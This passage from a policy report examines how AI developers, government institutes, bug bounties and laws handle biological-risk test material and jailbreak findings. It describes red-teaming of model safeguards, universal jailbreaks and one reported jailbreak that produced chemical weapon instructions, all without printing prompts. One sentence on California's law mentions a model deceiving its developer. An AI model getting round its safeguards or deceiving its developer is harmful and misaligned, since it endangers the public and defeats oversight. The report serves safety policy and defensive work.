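The UK AI Security Institute obtained much more than this when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that testers could examine the others separately, and it disabled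 the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Access on this scale makes testing faster but the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages and would find some of the same weaknesses much harder to discover. That is fair, although OpenAI also has an interest in readers believing it. A report of a weakness is more useful if it states what access the tester had and whether the attack still worked with every protection switched on.

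### From discovery to repair

OpenAI's account of the same project describes in unusual detail what happens to a finding. The institute began testing in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful questions. The institute reported each weakness privately, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular results.

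The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to train a classifier further. OpenAI also kept the institute's jailbreaks as a test set for later versions of its monitoring. The institute found several weaknesses in how OpenAI had configured the product by testing it end to end.

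By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The institute concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger, and OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding. OpenAI published both judgements in September 2025, after the two products had been released. It described the kinds of fixes it had made but did not describe any of the attacks.

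Training a new model can undo repairs made to the last one, so when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Software engineers call this regression testing. A developer that learns of a weakness after release has to repair it while people are using the model, whereas OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release.

Some failures escape this cycle because nobody has tested the place where they occur. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on conversations with its own contractors, so the filters could not protect those conversations, however well they performed in tests. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report on 14 August 2026, about four months after the gap ended, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* then reported it.

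### Bug bounties

Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks in biology. These programs are modeled on the "bug bounties" that software companies have long offered for security flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is open all year to accepted applicants and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants receive free access to a model with the current safeguards and a confidential set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic uses an internal grading guide to set the payment based on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are.

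OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of the programme's questions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for one that worked on five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI selects sign a non-disclosure agreement.

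OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever they submit.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that such terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public. A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be barred from warning the other companies or a government. The developers also grade the findings themselves, although admitting a serious one would embarrass them. People outside the bounties have even fewer options. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes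 for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model that produced them, whereas a software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. They want testers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and to inform governments and other affected developers immediately. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and publish statistics on how quickly companies respond. Software security has had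 such a body since 1988. Anthropic already runs a more open scheme for jailbreaks related to hacking, which requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets testers tell other companies, so at least one developer finds such terms workable in a related field.

### Trusted access for biologists

Because honest and malicious requests can look identical, even an accurate filter will block some legitimate scientists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Developers have responded with trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a less restricted service.

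OpenAI has separate access schemes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI limited the model to qualified American companies in April, then opened it in September to eligible organisations worldwide. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

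The terms for the general models pass much of the responsibility to the customer. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must prove its identity and may use the service only for the research in its approved application. It must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and name someone to watch for threats from its own staff. If a breach of the terms leads to claims by third parties, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI can withdraw access at any time without a refund.

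In May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its filters after manually checking each organisation's legitimacy and information security. Its current Life Sciences Verification Program offers several models with more permissive biology safeguards, including *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2. Anthropic developed access to Mythos-class models with the US government, and its *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August 2026 that the first participants had enrolled.

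BioTIER's middle tier is meant for arrangements like these. Marshall and colleagues would open it to verified researchers and reserve the top tier for those who test the safeguards. They warn that researchers may share their login details, and that a developer can verify a person's identity much more easily than their intentions. Sudarshan and Righetti recommend extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes a model's restrictions, and a separate safeguard report for each version offered. A refuse score of 99% for the public version of a model does not apply to the version that a vetted laboratory uses.

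## What do organisations share voluntarily, and with whom?

Trusted-access programmes give outsiders a less restricted model. Organisations share the questions, transcripts and findings from testing that model separately, mostly through voluntary, private arrangements. Contractors work under contract, developers warn each other through an industry agreement, and governments test models by arrangement with the companies. The Frontier Model Forum has published guidance on what each of these recipients, and the public, should see.

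### The Forum's reporting tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed sorting the contents of an evaluation report into three tiers by audience. Tier 1 is for everyone. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, meaning government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and intermediaries such as the Forum itself. Tier 3 is for those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, chiefly its developer and sometimes a government agency. Under the proposal, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will create no information or attention hazard.

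An imaginary report shows how items are sorted into tiers. In it, an evaluator tests whether an unreleased model, Model A, could help a student work out why a virology experiment has failed. The evaluator uses a public benchmark and 150 private questions, which 20 virologists also answer. Model A gets 55% of the private questions right and the virologists get 40%. The evaluator also discovers a kind of prompt that gets past the model's refusals. An asterisk in the table marks an item whose tier may change depending on the results.

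| Tier | Item | In the imaginary report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question | Can the model help a student diagnose failed experiments? |
| | Scientific domain | Virology |
| | High-level methods | Two sets of written questions, one public and one private |
| | Methods for public benchmarks | The full procedure for the public set |
| | Participant profile | 20 virologists, with their experience in biology and with AI |
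| | Models tested* | Model A |
| | Task examples* | One question, with the name of the virus removed |
| | Analysis methodology* | How the evaluator graded and averaged the answers |
| | Key high-level findings* | 55% for the model, 40% for the virologists |
| | Public benchmark results | All scores on the public set |
| | Study limitations | Few participants, and no laboratory work |
| 2. Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models* | Who might misuse the model, and where they would get stuck |
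| | In-depth methods | How specialists wrote and checked the private questions |
| | Detailed analysis and interpretation* | Which problems the model solved, and what that means for risk |
| | Model enhancements* | The tools and instructions that raised the model's score |
| 3. Private | Specific model vulnerabilities* | The prompts that got past the refusals |
| | Training data | Any data used to make the model better at the test |
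| | Private datasets | The 150 questions and their scoring guide |

The discovery about refusals changes how some of these items should be shared. Model A's name would normally be public, but the Forum would withhold it if the weakness could significantly increase biological risk. The evaluator should also withhold findings that point to the weakness until the developer has fixed it. In the meantime, the evaluator could tell a trusted network that a model has this kind of weakness, without naming the model or the method. Other items can be reclassified for different reasons. An example question that is still hazardous with the virus's name removed belongs in Tier 2 or 3, and a threat model for an extremely severe attack should stay mostly private.

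The Forum's guidance is harder to apply to a model that people already use. In one passage the Forum would name such a model so that outside security experts could help to fix it, but in another it would withhold the name of any model with a sufficiently serious weakness. SecureBio took a middle course with BioTIER, naming the most permissive model but not the theme on which most models failed.

The Forum suggests that evaluators may share a Tier 3 vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set period, such as 12 months. A fixed period gives the developer a reason to patch the vulnerability before it can be shared more widely. Twelve months is long for a model that the developer may replace within three months, but it may be too short for an open-weight model, because no patch can reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

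The experts whom the Forum consulted disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their model enhancements, also known as elicitation techniques. These are the tools, instructions or extra training that an evaluator uses to get the best performance from a model. Many experts favoured publication. A low score means little if the evaluator made little effort, and other researchers cannot reproduce a result without knowing how the evaluator got it. But details of how to improve a model's performance on dangerous tasks would also help an attacker. The Forum found too little agreement to put these details in Tier 1. It suggests publishing a rough account instead, such as the number of hours spent or the fact that the model had tools. This is better than nothing, though the number of hours is a poor measure of how skilfully the evaluator worked.

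Some experts also argue for more openness in every category when the report supports an "inability safety claim", which says that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the results contain less that could help an attacker. Outsiders also need enough detail to check the claim, because the case for releasing the model depends on it. But when a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

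The argument works better for results than for questions, because a hazardous question or scoring guide remains just as hazardous after a model fails the test. Even results are not always safe to publish. The two pandemic scientists concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked the capability in question, but OpenAI still withheld the findings behind their verdict. The tiers would let OpenAI show those findings to government specialists in confidence.

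The Frontier Model Forum called its tiers preliminary and said they would need regular review. Its *Publications* page, which has entries up to the end of July 2026, lists no revised version.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

A contractor that designs a test needs to know the developer's threat model, and one that red-teams a model may need a version without safeguards. The Forum's tiers allow for this, since they include key vendors in a trusted network and permit private datasets to go to evaluators who need them for a decision. But the binding terms are in the contracts, which companies rarely publish, so outsiders usually cannot tell how long a contractor may keep the transcripts or whether it may reuse its questions for another client. The bug bounties have strict public terms, but a consultancy that negotiates its own contract may get quite different ones.

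Some contractors also write tests with grant money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists a project in which Nemesys Insights, a consultancy that works with developers, wrote a benchmark on bacterial threats.

External auditors may soon need access too. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. It covers model safety in general, but an auditor would need to see much of the material in Tiers 2 and 3 to check the biological safeguards properly.

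Evaluators also send their findings to developers, but the two sides want different amounts of detail. A developer can repair a weakness faster with the exact prompts and answers, whereas an evaluator such as SecureBio wants to protect its questions from contamination. Jailbreaks are easier to share than knowledge questions because the purpose of a safeguard test is to get the developer to block the attack. UK AISI, for example, gave jailbreaks to OpenAI.

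The Forum lists private datasets in Tier 3, but a footnote adds that evaluators may want to share proprietary ones through a trusted network. Sharing them would spare several companies the expense of writing similar questions and make their scores easier to compare, but it would also give more people access to the questions.

### Developers and their competitors

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, which gives competitors a reason to warn each other. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all of the Forum's member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to do so. Lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year defining its scope. The Forum had also tried out briefings, helping to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when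 OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and the deliberate corruption of training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, including any that could help someone develop biological weapons

A finding about a model's biological knowledge would come under capabilities of concern, and a prompt that defeats its biology filter under vulnerabilities.

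The terms limit who receives the information and how they use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the participants. It lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A company may use a competitor's information to design evaluations, strengthen safeguards, detect misuse or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use a warning about the biological capabilities of a competitor's model to build a better biology product. The Forum also designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

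Members have used the agreement, although the published evidence is thin. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including guidance on model outputs and related evaluation datasets. Three months later it credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It did not say how many exchanges had taken place or give an example of one company fixing a weakness after a warning from another. The agreement itself is not public, and *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that outsiders therefore cannot examine whether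 or how members enforce it.

A larger limitation is that several important developers, including xAI and DeepSeek, are outside the agreement. Warnings among six companies have limited effect while a malicious user can switch to a more permissive model elsewhere. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion.

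The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Voluntary sharing is continuous and suits early warnings and near misses that would not qualify as incidents. The Forum worries that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. That concern seems realistic, though the Forum's own members would have to do the reporting.

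Three of the members, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have also begun to work together separately. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported in September that OpenAI had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to set up a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Common standards could make test results easier to exchange, but would not require anyone to share them.

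### Developers and government institutes

Developers share unreleased models with government institutes, but not usually with competitors. In the United States, CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that the centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026. xAI is outside the Forum's arrangement, so the US government has a testing agreement with at least one major developer that may not receive the other companies' warnings.

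NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI may test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. For biology, this could let officials compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons programmes, which a company normally could not do. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

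The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. By then it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

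The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So developers may be sharing at least as much with the government as before, while the public learns less about what the government finds. For now, the public has to rely heavily on the developers' own accounts of the tests.

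Britain's agreements are also voluntary. In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI. Particle.news' *UK Government and OpenAI Sign Voluntary AI Partnership* reports that it is non-binding and provides for technical insights to be shared with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In December the government signed a similar document with Google DeepMind, the *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, which runs for 36 months and states that it is not legally binding. Alongside it, UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a research agreement that provides for joint publications and shared access to data and ideas. The first research topics include the economic effects of AI and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. Biological testing is part of the older collaboration on frontier models that the research agreement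 builds on.

Anthropic has worked with UK AISI on similar terms. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary projects in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes access to test their safeguards. The governments wanted to understand the risks better, and the companies got help making their systems more secure. This mutual benefit probably explains why the exchange has worked without a legal requirement.

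In September 2026 the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. The reported aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The immediate worry was hacking, but withholding a model also delays biological tests. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model.

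The administration soon lifted the restriction, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House. But a request from a third party had been enough to put that access in doubt. Major releases are only weeks apart, so even a short interruption can mean that a model reaches the public before UK AISI has tested it.

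### The public, and managed access

Most frontier developers publish a report on each new model's safety tests, but these reports do not always follow the Forum's recommendation to include one example question from every benchmark evaluation, with hazardous details removed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked three reports that Forum members published soon after the recommendation and found no examples in any of them. Information hazards are a weak justification for leaving the examples out, since the members had agreed on a way to publish them safely.

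Researchers can sometimes get sensitive, non-public material through managed access, in which the holder releases it only to vetted applicants on stated conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test works roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum describes the dataset as available to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biological safety, so eligibility is fairly broad and depends mainly on a person's job. SecureBio's terms for BioTIER are somewhat stricter.

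A study of DNA screening led to a more formal scheme. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI design tools could produce altered versions of proteins of concern that the screening software would miss. The software often missed them, so the researchers worked with its makers on patches, which greatly improved detection but did not catch everything.

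Other scientists would need the data and code to check the result, but anyone who wanted to exploit the remaining gaps would need them too. The researchers placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and biosecurity experts review each request. Successful applicants sign a use agreement with confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for releasing material when it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

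Applying to an intermediary has an advantage over applying to the researchers themselves, because IBBIS has no stake in whether the result holds up. Researchers may be reluctant to help a critic, and a company may not want to help a competitor. The scheme is also more cautious than the Forum's tiers about patched vulnerabilities. The Forum would allow wider sharing after a patch, but this material stayed restricted because the patches were incomplete. However, each application takes time and expert attention, which would be a serious problem for evaluators who have only two or three weeks with a model before its release.

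These arrangements all cover what people learn by testing a finished system. Biosecurity Data Levels, which researchers proposed in February 2026, would apply earlier, to the pathogen data used to train models. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open. Restrictions would apply to a small share, such as new measurements that link a virus's genetic sequence to how easily it spreads, and would tighten at higher levels.

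Partly for commercial reasons, the Frontier Model Forum would keep training data private if they improve a model's score on a biology test, but it would let a developer announce that it had left out a subject such as virology. The proposed levels would instead classify data by hazard, regardless of who owned them, and let approved scientists continue to use them. The levels would probably do most to limit specialised models that learn directly from biological measurements. Even if the levels worked well, evaluators would still have to test general-purpose models, because these can learn a good deal of virology from published papers and textbooks.

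## What does the law require developers to report?

The European Union requires developers to assess their models for biological risk, and its code of practice has them send a regulator a detailed account. California requires them to publish a summary. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. None of these laws requires developers to publish their test questions, prompts or models' answers.

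### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which frontier models exceed. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and must also reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025). The European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

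Most of the detail on what to report is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company has complied with the Act. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and has promised them "increased trust". A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

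Signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and send the results to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report by the time the model reaches the EU market. In the report, they explain how they tested the model, what they found, which safeguards they use and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They also include random samples of the inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Some of this material would be kept from the public under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, and the Act requires officials to keep it confidential. Developers may redact the report they send to the AI Office only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter to American companies whose test material falls under US export controls.

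A developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval on the day it submits the report. It can sometimes send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. The Commission can demand changes or a withdrawal after release. At the current pace of releases, a two-month review of one report would barely finish before the next report arrived.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the new model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception could cover some of the closely related versions that developers now release weeks apart, but not one that is clearly more capable in biology. The developer attaches any reports from outside evaluators as far as confidentiality terms allow, and the evaluators keep control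 over publication.

Developers publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and the safeguards at a high level. Developers may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

A dangerous test result does not count as a serious incident because the Act's definition requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The Code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission also expects developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI finds this reading compelling but notes that the documents behind it are not binding on companies or courts.

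Officials will also have their own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. SecureBio already had a similar contract with CAISI in the United States.

Models built specifically for biology may be exempt from all these duties. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that generates only protein sequences does not clearly qualify. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* argues that this contradicts the Act's clear concern about models that work with biological sequences. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026)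 examined one such protein model and found the Act's wording ambiguous. They thought it desirable to require the providers of ESM3 and similar models to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

### GovAI's study of the European rules

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines how well the rules work for biology. GovAI belongs to the FAR.AI consortium, so it has a stake in what the AI Office does. GovAI's main criticism is that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk and what they tell the office.

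Officials cannot easily compare the reports they receive, because developers use different methods, baselines and formats. GovAI recommends that developers report uplift in a standard format. This would make differences in baseline easy to see, but the results would still not be comparable until developers agreed on one baseline.

Evaluations have also focused on the ordinary public version of each model and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. GovAI's top priority is an evaluation of these programmes, which would cover models such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

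Finally, the AI Office has limited information about what developers do when they discover a problem, before or after release. GovAI wants developers to set up procedures for monitoring released models, passing biological findings to the right people and reporting incidents. It also recommends that they state in advance how they will respond when a model reaches each capability threshold. An official could then check whether a company responded as promised when a model reached one.

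GovAI's other priority is reporting how well safeguards perform and withstand deliberate misuse. These reports would need regular updates because safeguard scores, such as Grok 4.7's on BioTIER, can change within weeks.

Some of GovAI's nine recommendations depend on a revised Code or new guidance from the AI Office. Developers could adopt many of the others now, but a company that reports its weaknesses in full may look worse than a competitor that uses its discretion to report less.

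### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this with the EU Act, under which developers report directly to regulators. Under SB 53, developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

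Another law firm, ZwillGen, notes that a system card can fulfil these duties. The large developers were already publishing system cards, so the law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules, likewise found that modest state proposals that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

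SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, if that help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is easy to apply to a fact in a textbook, but harder when a model combines many public facts into something new, because the developer has to decide whether any public source is similar enough.

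SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that, without robust third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But someone must first discover that a statement is false, which is difficult without seeing the tests. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October on a push for mandatory audits in California, where lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

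The law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But because the law requires only summaries, a developer can leave a detail out of a summary without having to explain the omission.

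California requires frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services two kinds of reports, both exempt from public-records requests. Large developers must send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

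Most of these incidents involve actual harm, such as injuries after someone steals a model. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's failure to run its biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations would probably not have qualified, because no harm was reported. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a similar gap could still raise a legal question.

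### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The law is similar to California's, and developers will probably publish one report for both states, with the same redactions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final text dropped a requirement for third-party audits and lowered the fines. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

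A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can write further rules, so the reporting duties may grow. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office may also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports.

### An example: a model that crosses a biological threshold

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU Code finishes Model B in March and starts using it for its own research. Tests of the model without safeguards show that it could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon, which crosses the company's threshold. An outside evaluator confirms the result and finds a jailbreak, which the company fixes. In June the company releases Model B in California and the EU with strong filters.

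Neither regulator will necessarily learn of the result before June. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the computing threshold, but that notice covers the size of the training run, not biology. California receives a summary of risks from internal use. The company might reasonably conclude that the danger comes from members of the public, who do not yet have access, and leave the biological result out of that summary. The table shows what each audience should receive on release.

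| Item | EU AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B crossed the threshold | Yes | Only the published report | Yes, in a summary |
| Test methods and scores | In detail | Only the published report | At a high level |
| Questions and answers | Random samples | None | None required |
| Outside evaluator's work | The evaluator's report, if confidentiality terms allow | Only the published report | How far the evaluator was involved |
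| The repaired jailbreak | Covered by the account of safeguard testing | Only the published report | The company may withhold it |

California's officials learn only what the company publishes about the release on its website. They would need to open an investigation to see the underlying tests, and the published summary might give them little reason to start one.

If someone later uses Model B to injure people, the company will probably have to report it in both California and the EU. California requires no incident report if someone gets past the filters but nobody is hurt. Under the EU Code, the company must update its Model Report if the discovery seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A single jailbreak that the company fixes within a day might not meet that test.

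### Federal review and the bills before Congress

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary federal review of AI models for hacking risks before release. Under the order, a classified benchmarking process is to determine which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers can then give the government 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing or preclearance regime (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

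A model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking could fall outside the order. The leading models are strong in both, so the agencies may well examine most of the models that matter for biosecurity. But the order sets up no biological tests, which depend instead on the companies' voluntary agreements with CAISI. The Congressional Research Service adds that companies taking part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become a target for attackers. A collection of biological test material would also be an obvious target.

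The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Stan reports that the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, besides the December deadline for hiring auditors.

Three proposals in Congress would make testing compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's publication requirements could remain in force.

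Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican lead sponsor of the earlier version introduced in July, has not formally joined the new one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations, so developers would probably have to share sensitive test material with another outside body.

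The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, so they could have discovered Model B's biological capability in March. With evaluators on site, less hazardous material might have to leave the company, although they would still need a secure way to report their findings. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The bill would also mandate safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

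The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with three sponsors, one of them a Republican. Representative Don Beyer, another sponsor, said in November that they were still seeking comments from experts. The government would need many more specialists, given the small budget of the Commerce Department's existing testing centre. The bill would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

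## When does passing test material to a colleague count as an export?

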